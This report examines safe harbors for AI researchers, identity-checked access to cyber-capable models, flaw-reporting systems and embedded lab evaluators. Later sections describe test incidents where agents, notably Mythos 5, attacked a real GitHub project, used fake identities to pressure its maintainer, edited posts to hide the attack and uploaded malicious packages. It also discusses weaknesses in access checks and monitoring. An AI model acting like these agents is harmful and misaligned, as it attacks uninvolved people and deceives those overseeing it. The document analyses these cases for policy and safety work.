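Companies have to opt in to HackerOne's AI safe harbor, whereas its older safe harbor for ordinary security research is on by default in new programs. A company that opts in gets a badge on its program page and has to ask its HackerOne contact if it later wants to switch the AI terms off. Adopting the terms doesn't change which systems a program covers, so researchers should check that a program with the badge covers the chatbot they want to test.

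HackerOne's launch announcement (2026) named no adopters. It listed Anthropic, General Motors, Goldman Sachs and the US Defense Department as customers, which shows only that they could adopt the terms. OpenAI runs its security bounty through a competitor, Bugcrowd, and would have to write similar terms itself.

The terms don't bind other companies. If a bank adopts them for a chatbot built on OpenAI's model, OpenAI may see a tester's jailbreaks coming through the bank's account and cut off the bank's access. The bank would then have a strong reason to drop its program.

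### Where to send a report

Every safe harbor depends on reporting, so testers need to be able to find out where to report. Longpre's 2025 paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* called for a more robust system for outsiders to disclose flaws in general-purpose AI, and HackerOne lists the paper among the recommendations its AI terms follow. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and built a shared one.

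They found that even experienced AI researchers often didn't know where to report a flaw. Some developers had two or three addresses for different kinds of problem. The forms ranged from 7 questions, on OpenAI's Bugcrowd page, to 53 at MITRE, a nonprofit that catalogs attacks on AI. Only three of the 12 forms accepted anonymous reports. Recipients didn't normally pass a report on to other companies with the same flaw, so the finder had to write to each of them.

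This confusion weakens one of the better conduct tests. A reviewer may see bad faith when someone posts a jailbreak on social media without telling the developer, but that person may just not have found the right form. A company should make its reporting channel easy to find before it holds a failure to report against anyone.

FLARE-AI is a single form with six required questions, plus others that depend on the answers. The software turns the answers into a standard report that other organizations' computers can read. The user can download the report and send it themselves, or have the system send it to several developers, public databases and coordinating bodies at once. The team consulted 49 people at 32 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and had red teamers try the form on flaws they had already found.

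When several companies' models share a flaw, a single report would let all of them start fixing it on the same day. It would also give the tester a dated record that none of the companies controls, which could help if the tester's good faith were later disputed. But more people would learn of the attack before anyone had fixed it, so the tester would need to choose recipients carefully. Filing through FLARE-AI also doesn't oblige the companies that receive the report to leave the tester's account open.

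Anonymous reporting protects people from retaliation, but a reporter who later loses an account has to prove that the report was theirs. A receipt with a secret code would provide that proof, and the reporter could stay anonymous unless they needed to claim protection.

Some findings are illegal to keep or send, whatever the reason. If a tester gets an image model to produce sexual images of children, attaching those images to a report could be a crime. Of the 12 existing systems, only the AI Incident Database gave reporters guidance on such material. FLARE-AI also provides this guidance.

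### The EU code's promise to evaluators

The strongest written promise against retaliation is in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, applies to the most advanced models.

Companies that sign agree to give an "adequate number" of independent outside evaluators free access to these models after release. Evaluators get the most capable version on the market and the model's written reasoning steps, if there are any. They also get the version with the fewest safeguards, so they can see what the model could do if somebody removed the safeguards. A company can skip this if a model is no riskier than one it has already shown to be safe.

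The company may not take "any legal or technical retaliation" against evaluators for testing or for publishing what they find. "Technical" presumably covers closing an account. To keep this protection, evaluators must meet five conditions:

- They don't deliberately disrupt the model's availability without permission.
- They don't deliberately access confidential user data unlawfully, and if they come across any, they take only what they need, share none of it and delete it as soon as the law allows.
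- They don't deliberately use their access for anything that seriously endangers the public.
- They don't use their findings to threaten anyone.
- They follow the company's published disclosure procedure.

The conditions do not include a general requirement of good faith. Three depend on whether the person acted deliberately, but none depends on why they became an evaluator, so someone who dislikes the company has the same protection as someone who admires it.

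The disclosure procedure can't let the company delay publication by more than 30 business days, or about six weeks, which is much shorter than the 90 days usual in security research. The exception is when a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, such as when publishing a finding would make a serious risk materially worse. A company may well invoke this exception for a powerful jailbreak, since these are the most dangerous findings to publish.

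Anthropic has signed the code, so this limit looks hard to reconcile with its bounty program, under which a jailbreak can be kept secret indefinitely. But the two may apply to different people. The code protects evaluators who get access under it, and they must not depend financially on the company. A bounty hunter who has signed a separate agreement and relies on Anthropic's rewards for income might not qualify.

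An uninvited tester probably doesn't qualify either. Companies must publish their criteria for choosing evaluators, but they still choose them, so meeting the conduct conditions protects only testers who have already qualified by status. A company could technically comply with the code by admitting only a few large organizations.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Cohere from the 2024 comparison as signatories. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta, Midjourney and Inflection are not listed.

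### American bills and Connecticut's definition

*A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) pointed out that the US Congress had encouraged companies to protect security researchers but had not done the same for AI safety researchers. Stanford HAI's brief recommended that policymakers require safe harbors if companies didn't adopt them voluntarily.

State legislators have so far focused on developers. In August 2026 the disclose.io project reviewed ten bills on advanced AI from seven states in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). Four had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. They require large developers to take steps such as publishing safety plans and reporting serious incidents. None of the ten creates a new offense for researchers or a safe harbor for people who use an advanced model in authorized security work.

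The review argues that the bills could still make testers' work harder. Many would require developers to plan for cyberattacks that involve their models. A Michigan bill covers any attack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model", whether or not the system's owner had agreed to the test. A legal duty to prevent attacks gives a developer another reason to refuse a request that might be an attack or a test.

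This is a prediction about how companies will behave, as disclose.io acknowledges. AI companies were refusing such requests before anyone drafted these bills. The bills also concern mass-casualty or billion-dollar disasters, and no ordinary security test causes harm on that scale. But a developer can't tell in advance which request will lead to a disaster, so it may restrict its models' general ability to break into computers, which testers also need.

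California's law and several others cover attacks that a model carries out with "no meaningful human oversight". This wording excludes a consultant who directs each step, but it could include an AI agent that scans a client's network overnight with the client's permission.

Connecticut's law handles this better. It defines a cyberattack as access "without authorization", or beyond the authorization given, that damages data or a system or makes either unavailable. A test the owner approved is therefore not a cyberattack, whether a person or an agent runs it. The definition depends on permission, which a signed contract can prove, rather than on the tester's motive.

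It still isn't a safe harbor, because a developer can treat an approved test as misuse and close the account. It also does little for volunteers who probe someone's network without being asked, since they have no permission to show. And a developer can apply the distinction only if it knows whether the user has permission.

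## Identity checks for access to models with dangerous cyber skills

A developer that wants to know whether a user has permission to attack a network can start by checking who the user is. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began doing this through trusted access, in which a company loosens a model's safeguards for users whose identity or work it has checked. Unlike a safe harbor, trusted access doesn't promise these users protection from lawsuits or bans.

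Other users get little help with hacking, even for honest purposes. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company's public models block most cyber work because the skills that let a security team find and fix a flaw also let a criminal exploit it. In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the German security blogger van de Meer describes how, in the middle of a session, a filter classed a request as "cyber" and stopped the answer, and a weaker model took over. The filters examine everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so text the user never wrote can set one off. Van de Meer applied for verification that day and got access after an identity check.

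### How OpenAI's program grew

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals whose work was interrupted by filters could verify their identity through an automated check. Teams that wanted a more permissive model had to ask for an invitation, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026).

In April OpenAI announced it would expand the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and added higher tiers. Anyone who passed the basic check got existing models with fewer refusals. People willing to prove that they worked in cyber defense could also request GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version OpenAI had trained to refuse less. It could analyze compiled software without the source code, which helps both people who study malware and people looking for a way into someone else's product.

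The program is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's suite of security products, and has two main tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analyzing malware and responding to break-ins. Daybreak Red adds authorized attacks and more advanced research into flaws. Red allows far more than ordinary access. In an internal OpenAI evaluation, the specialized model GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of advanced cybersecurity requests, compared with 1.5% for the standard GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model*. An impostor who gets approval therefore gains a great deal, and honest testers can hardly do this kind of work with OpenAI's models until they are approved.

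In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "critical" level of cyber risk on the company's own scale, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Blue approval alone doesn't loosen the safeguards on that model or on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. To use GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI launched on November 5, users need a separate approval in addition to Red.

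### Anthropic's one model with two names

Anthropic sells its most capable model in two versions. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that both are the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, so Anthropic makes it available to all users. Mythos 5.2 is for people and organizations that Anthropic has vetted.

The safeguards seem to have little effect on users' work outside those fields. On a test of scientific research by AI agents, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. This suggests that a company can restrict one dangerous skill without making the model much worse for other users, though one benchmark can't rule out bigger losses in particular sciences.

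The announcement invites organizations to apply for Mythos, but Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also allows individuals to apply for the lowest tier. Every tier includes Mythos 5.2.

| Tier | Who can apply | What applicants must show | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Adults, organizations and governments | Identity and the defensive work they plan | Fewer refusals for defensive work, on some models |
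| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organizations | Identity, security expertise and the work they plan | Fewer refusals on the newest models, and GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Cyber | Organizations with Red | A separate approval and a verified security setup | A specialized model for finding and testing flaws |
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organizations with a paid account | Photo ID, business details for organizations, and a description of their work | Defensive work, including checking whether a flaw is real |
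| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organizations, for up to 75 users | A record of professional testing, staff background checks and strict account security | Authorized break-in tests and the writing of exploits |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organizations, for up to 25 users | Authority to test critical systems, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | Tests of systems such as power grids and flight software |

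### What a photo and a passport prove

To verify as an individual with Anthropic, a person needs a physical government ID and may have to take a live selfie. If the check works, the company knows that a real person with that name and face applied. It can then refuse the same person if they return with a new email address after a ban, and it has a name to give the police. Criminals who don't want to leave a name will probably stay away or look for someone else's account to use.

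An identity check provides almost no evidence of a person's purpose. One of the undergraduate hackers Anthropic identified had interned at a security company. A similar student in a country where Anthropic offers its service would have a genuine ID and could truthfully describe research on security products. The extortionist who claimed to have earned bug bounties could have cited those payments as proof of good work.

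Applicants for the higher tiers have to prove more. In 2025, by contrast, spies told Claude they worked for a legitimate security firm and didn't have to prove it. To get Red Team Access, a small testing firm must have been registered for at least a year and describe its services publicly. It also needs at least two testers with recognized certificates and a recent contract, test report or client reference. Anthropic prefers evidence it can look up in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

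An intelligence agency could create a company that meets those conditions, but it would have to start a year in advance and could lose the whole investment if Anthropic caught it once. A thief who wants to rob a dentist's office this week probably couldn't do that. Defense Access is much easier to get. Individuals must verify their identity, describe their work and accept the terms, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

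### Who is at the keyboard

An identity check verifies who someone is only when they apply. A colleague may later borrow the account, or an attacker may steal the credentials, as the hijackers did with other customers' API keys. Both companies try to prevent this with account security rules.

Defense Access requires organizations to use a second login step and replace API keys at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, they will need a login method that resists phishing, and long-lived keys will no longer work. The two higher tiers already disable API keys and require company-controlled devices. OpenAI limits GPT-6 Cyber to approved internet addresses.

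These measures work better against theft than against sharing. An employee could let a friend use an approved laptop and still satisfy nearly all of them. Anthropic's Defense Access also has no default limit on users, and on Team plans it covers everyone in the organization. The application requires details about the organization and the applicant, so most people with access may never have shown Anthropic an ID. Red Team Access is stricter, since only members of the team named in the application can join, but the applying company vouches for their background checks.

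People also sell access. According to CyberScoop, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported on November 24, 2026 that attacks using AI agents had risen markedly and that some attackers relied on illicitly resold access to models. A verified account would be worth more to such buyers because the model would refuse fewer of their requests, though the report isn't evidence that anyone had resold one. If a verified person did sell access, the company would be able to identify only the seller.

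OpenAI forbids customers to resell Daybreak access or pass it on through their own products. Anthropic can remove a firm for serving customers without approval. A security firm that wants to use Claude on behalf of clients needs separate approval for each service, and in a managed service only the firm's own staff may prompt the model. That rule keeps honest firms from becoming resellers by accident, but to catch dishonest ones, the AI company still has to notice when one account's activity looks like that of many people.

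### What the companies still monitor

Both companies keep monitoring approved users. OpenAI's usage policies still prohibit them from stealing data, deploying malware and testing systems without authorization. The looser safeguards are off by default, and users of OpenAI's Codex app switch them on for individual requests. This could later help an investigator distinguish the requests for which a user claimed a security purpose from the rest.

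Anthropic keeps Mythos prompts and answers for 30 days by default, and its program normally requires that humans can review what automated filters flag. The program bans some activities in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks, and any request with stated malicious intent.

Monitoring lets a company consider how users behave, when it would otherwise judge them mostly on who they are. It works better when the company knows who holds the account, because the company can then connect requests that look harmless individually. The drawback for honest testers is that their conversations may describe flaws nobody has fixed yet, and a leak of 30 days of those conversations would be very useful to criminals.

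Some customers have agreements that nobody will keep their data, which makes a pattern spread over many requests hard to see. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, describes a system for this problem that entered public beta on November 24. It flags possible misuse while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud storage. A customer could presumably still tamper with records it controls, so the system seems better suited to catching misuse by a rogue employee than by the company itself.

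### Permission to attack a particular system

Even a perfect identity check and a complete log would not show whether the tester has permission from the system's owner. A consultant hired to test a hospital's network and a criminal attacking the same network may send the model identical requests under their real names.

OpenAI limits Daybreak to systems that users own, operate or have explicit authorization to test. For Red Team Access, Anthropic asks companies with their own testers to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. But the applicant, rather than the system's owner, provides this confirmation.

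OpenAI says in *GPT‑6 Cyber* that it trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set. That should make it less common for an agent to accidentally access somebody else's server. It's less useful against an impostor, who can include the victim's server in the scope.

The companies could check more than they do. When a customer uses Claude through a cloud provider, Anthropic has them run a command to prove that they administer the cloud account. A similar step could show that a tester controls the target system or has its owner's permission. This wouldn't suit every job, because some clients hire testers to see whether their own staff notice an intrusion, but a senior manager could approve those tests privately.

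### Wide access or a chosen few

In April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about who should get such models first. Anthropic had just announced Project Glasswing, which gave an early version of Mythos to a group of large technology companies, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. OpenAI promised access to thousands of verified people. Fouad Matin, a researcher at OpenAI, said no one should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*.

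Anthropic's main argument for limiting access to a small group was that defenders needed a head start. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that similar capabilities would soon spread to people who wouldn't use them safely. If the makers of widely used software could find its flaws first, they could protect many people who never used the model. Anthropic also didn't think it could safely give everyone access. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing*, neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards robust enough to stop misuse of such a model.

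*Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. That is a strong argument for giving them the model, though it doesn't show that a wider group would have done worse. The flaws also need to be fixed once found, and Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in October that the work had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

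OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) aimed to make advanced defensive tools available to legitimate users, large and small. The company wrote that it wasn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted clear, objective criteria, such as identity checks, and as much automation as possible. A hospital's lone security administrator could then qualify without knowing anyone at OpenAI. In 2024, testers had suspected that such connections were a real advantage.

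People object to wide access because each additional user is another chance to admit an impostor. Access limited to a small number of organizations also carries this risk, since they can include many people. Anthropic later added about 150 organizations to Glasswing, for a total of roughly 200, and in October it said members would move to the Specialized tier. If each filled its 25 places, about 5,000 people would have the least restricted version of Mythos. These people would at least have employers who know them and can dismiss them, while OpenAI's individual users may not.

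OpenAI's criteria have also turned out less objective than it promised. It considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which applicants can't check for themselves before applying. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) lists participants that are mostly large banks and technology or security companies. Anthropic's program started out more exclusive than OpenAI's, but Anthropic now publishes a more detailed list of acceptable evidence, although meeting it doesn't guarantee approval.

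By the end of 2026 the programs looked much alike. Both admit individuals to the lowest tier and reserve offensive work for organizations. In one respect Anthropic is now more permissive with individuals than OpenAI, a reversal of their earlier positions. Defense Access lets individuals use Anthropic's strongest model with looser cyber safeguards, while Daybreak Blue keeps the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra.

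### Who is left out

These restrictions hurt solo penetration testers the most. Clients hire them to break into their systems, which is legal and authorized work, but both AI companies close their higher tiers to individuals. Forming a company wouldn't help quickly at Anthropic because of the one-year and two-tester rules, unless the new firm had other proof, such as recent public credit for finding a flaw.

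OpenAI also excludes people under 18, although some capable hackers are teenagers. A researcher who works under a pseudonym, as log4j does, may have to give a company their legal name, which is a lot to ask of someone whose government punishes security research. Volunteers who look for flaws in other people's systems without an invitation can't get access for that work either, though Anthropic does cover independent bug bounty research and coordinated disclosure within a bounty program's rules.

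Access can also depend on nationality. Export controls interrupted access to Mythos 5 during 2026, and Anthropic restored it to a set of US organizations after the US government approved. A foreign defender could have passed all of Anthropic's checks and still lost access.

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that controlling access to models gives AI companies a new kind of power, since access now affects which security firms can compete. A startup that waits months for approval may lose customers to a rival that already has it. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be the ideal place for this kind of work. For now, the company makes the decisions, and the US government is involved in the top tier.

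As a partial solution for people who can't get direct access, Anthropic gives them the model's results instead. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) reasons that the greatest risk comes from letting users steer the model themselves. Business customers can therefore have Mythos scan their code and receive a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but they can't ask it for an attack. Since October, open-source projects have been able to get free regular scans.

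This avoids much of the problem of judging good faith, because a patch is far more useful to an owner than to a thief. But a list of flaws can help either one, so it still matters whose code the model scans. The approach also doesn't help a tester who needs to show a skeptical client that an attack would work.

### Refusals, removals and missing figures

Applicants whom Anthropic turns down can try again after seven days with better evidence. If each review takes the two days the company aims for, an honest researcher refused once by mistake would lose at least nine days. That is much shorter than the months vetted researchers wait under the EU's rules, but it can still be too long when a client is under attack. Red Team reviews are meant to take two weeks and have been running late because of high demand.

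Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Researchers objected to similar wording in 2024. The wording is easier to defend here, because the company may have to act within minutes if someone is misusing a model that can break into networks. But a fast suspension could still be reviewed afterward, and neither company's guide to its program offers an appeal to anyone outside the company.

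The guides also don't say how many applicants were approved, refused or later removed, and they describe no cases of misuse by approved users. Applicants therefore can't tell how often the checks turn away honest people. A low removal rate could mean that the checks work or that the monitoring misses misuse, so the companies would need to publish other figures too. The most useful would be how many refused applicants succeeded on a second try and how many removed users turned out to have been attacking someone.

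### Researchers who test the model itself

Trusted access is designed for people who use AI to test other systems. It is much less useful to people testing whether the AI model itself is safe. A researcher who studies jailbreaks needs the ordinary safeguards in place, because the public relies on them, but verification relaxes some of them. Approval also doesn't authorize an attack on the model.

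A verified account could still help researchers measure more accurately how much damage a model could do once someone has got past its safeguards, because they could test a version with fewer of them. But Anthropic's cyber program leaves the biology safeguards in place, and the tiers with the fewest restrictions aren't open to individuals. Most testing of this kind takes place by arrangement with the model's developer. In April, for example, OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to the US and British governments' AI testing institutes so that they could evaluate its abilities and safeguards.

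## Appointed evaluators, and an official test that reached a real software project

When a developer arranges for outsiders to test its model, it chooses the testers, and a contract states what they may see and publish. This avoids much of the guesswork about good faith, because the developer has vetted the testers and can point to a clause if one of them breaks a rule. The contract also permits them to probe the developer's own systems, but it can't authorize them to touch anyone else's. In July 2026, a British government test reached a real software project that belonged to someone else.

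### Six people at Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, the nonprofit that had investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face accident. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Evaluators can see that material and publish their conclusions. Anthropic wants them to be expert and independent, which rules out anyone who owns shares in the company or depends on it financially.

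Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, describes the terms of METR's access to Anthropic. Six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

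Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, but its other evaluators get less access than METR and have more limited rights to publish.

### Four pilots at OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that his company would also grant "employee level" access. On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the program as much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of evaluators but agreed that the access fell short.

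METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and can set its own priorities within that run. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. Transluce will review OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work.

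Transluce published its conditions in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Apollo Research published its own in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six weeks from early December | Six people for four months |
| Access | Much like that of Anthropic's own risk teams | A handful of models, selected internal tests and many past transcripts | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff |
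| What the company can remove | Narrow categories, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavorable |
| What the evaluator can say about the limits | Whether a redaction was justified | Which requests OpenAI refused, and how that affected the conclusions | How redactions affected the conclusions |

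Transluce also can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. That is a large gap, because a company's newest and least tested models are often still internal.

Apollo Research is under a different restriction and can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The rule gives OpenAI some control over what its staff reveal, but it also puts in writing how such conversations work, which was in dispute when OpenAI fired three safety researchers that autumn.

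OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. A delay makes sense if an evaluator has found a flaw that criminals could use immediately, but it would be harder to defend if it held back an awkward finding until after the model's release. On November 5, METR published a long assessment it had done at Anthropic, a week after its staff finished the work.

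### Money and removal

METR took no payment from Anthropic for that assessment, though it used free tokens (credit for running the company's models), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI either. OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs and provides devices and a place to work.

A company can influence evaluators without paying them. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any request for more access. Transluce can take a disagreement to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive Transluce's unredacted report.

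When contracts are short, a company seldom needs to remove an evaluator because it can decline to renew. METR's separate agreement to investigate security incidents at Anthropic ran for eight weeks and could be extended only if both sides wanted to. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody mentions it.

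### Is the access worth it?

The argument for embedding evaluators in AI companies is that outsiders who see only the finished model miss much of the danger. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model can do serious damage while the company is using it internally, long before release, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. Risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place it uses a model, which someone jailbreaking the model from a paid account can't find out. Apollo Research stands to gain from the conclusion, but a test of a finished product can't catch an accident that happened months earlier.

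In a public report in August, for example, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. It let METR read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in that version and called it plausible that the true factor was above two. Using figures available only in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

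The public still can't check METR's work. METR said Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. When a House of Commons committee asked about the omissions, White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused to provide the full report because the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted in the letter that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work."

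In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a research center that hosts some of them. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and adds that METR has too few people for the job and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke.

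The objection about authority is the hardest to answer. Anthropic compares METR to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners. The objection about social ties is more open to dispute, since METR publicly criticized both the redactions and Anthropic's wording. That is only modest evidence of independence, because Anthropic's chief executive had already named the speed of AI research as a main concern, so METR's main finding can't have been very unwelcome.

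Even a government tester needs the developer's cooperation. In September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the first time the company had bypassed the institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026).

### What AISI left open in July 2026

AISI is a British government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. In July 2026 it was comparing two simulated computer networks as tests of hacking skill. It asked AI agents to find a protected piece of data on a network and ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, including 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5.

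AISI kept the agents on isolated virtual machines, and none tried to break out into AISI's other systems. But according to its *Incident Report*, the institute had deliberately gone without two protections. It gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. As a trusted partner of the developers, it had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work.

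Nobody had told the agents what they couldn't do online. AISI thought such instructions weren't clearly necessary for models that had been through safety training. In some runs, a mistake in the task description led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its limits. That mistake explains only part of what followed, since agents also went too far in runs with a correct description.

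AISI had no system for watching the runs as they happened. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models, and acknowledges it didn't revisit that decision quickly enough.

### The attack and the alarm

In 10 of the 122 runs, agents acted against real people or organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project on GitHub, a code-sharing site. It then used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) quotes Anthropic calling this "a severe form of dishonesty."

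The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but some actions had limited effects outside the test, and the maintainer had to deal with several fake people. The institute admits that in several cases the agent failed only because people were alert.

The activity began on July 25. On the morning of July 28, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour. Later that day they disabled access to the models for all users and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*.

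AISI published its report on August 4, a week after the alarm. It had told GitHub first, and the two worked together to remove what the agent had left behind and warn the users it had contacted. GitHub confirmed that some of the agent's actions had broken its terms of service.

### Why telling the agent to behave is not enough

AISI used to allow internet access by default in cyber testing, but it now requires its staff to justify internet access for a test. It is also adding finer network controls, live monitoring that can block an agent, and checks that each task has a proper solution. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

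Follow-up work that AISI (2026) published on the same day as Anthropic's assessment suggests that giving the agent clearer instructions, an easier fix, wouldn't be reliable. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation with no internet connection. Agents on long tasks periodically summarize their progress and continue from the summary. The researchers edited that summary just before the attack, adding up to 16 pieces of information that stated or implied that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test.

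Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 edits. Yet when the researchers separately asked it about the same situation, it usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. Adding a section that told it not to attack reduced the attacks to 3 of 25 samples. A rule in the original instructions might work better than one in a summary, but a tester who relies on wording alone is taking a risk with other people's systems. Blocking the connection at the network doesn't depend on the model's judgment.

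### A trusted tester with poor precautions

No good-faith test based on status or motive would have caught this problem. AISI is a public body whose job is to find dangerous behavior, and it had the developers' permission to run their models without filters. Its staff had nothing to gain from attacking a stranger's software project.

Conduct tests give a more mixed result. AISI would easily meet the parts of the US Justice Department's definition that cover purpose and the use of findings. But the definition also requires activity "designed to avoid any harm", which is hard to claim for a test with open internet access, no filters and no live monitoring. Portugal's legal ban on social engineering would also be a problem. After the alarm, however, AISI did nearly everything a conduct test could require.

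Private testing has also reached real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real organizations' systems during tests built by one outside partner, which Forkast identifies as Irregular. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package, and 15 real systems downloaded it.

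These tests went further than AISI's, and people took longer to notice. Anthropic did not find one intrusion from January 2026 until August, after an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. But the firm was working with Anthropic, which investigated the cases, notified the affected parties and published an account, all of which an independent tester would have to do alone.

### If a private researcher had run the test

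Suppose an independent researcher downloaded a powerful model and left it running as an agent over a weekend, and it did what Mythos 5 did. The example uses a downloaded model because the researcher couldn't have used Mythos 5 without its filters.

They would probably find out later than AISI did, because few people have a security team watching the traffic from their spare server. The first sign might be a suspended GitHub account or an angry public post from the maintainer. A prompt report is normally some of the best evidence of good faith, but by then the researcher would be answering an accusation, and the report would look like an excuse. GitHub would have seen fake accounts, malicious code and traffic through Tor, just as it would from a criminal.

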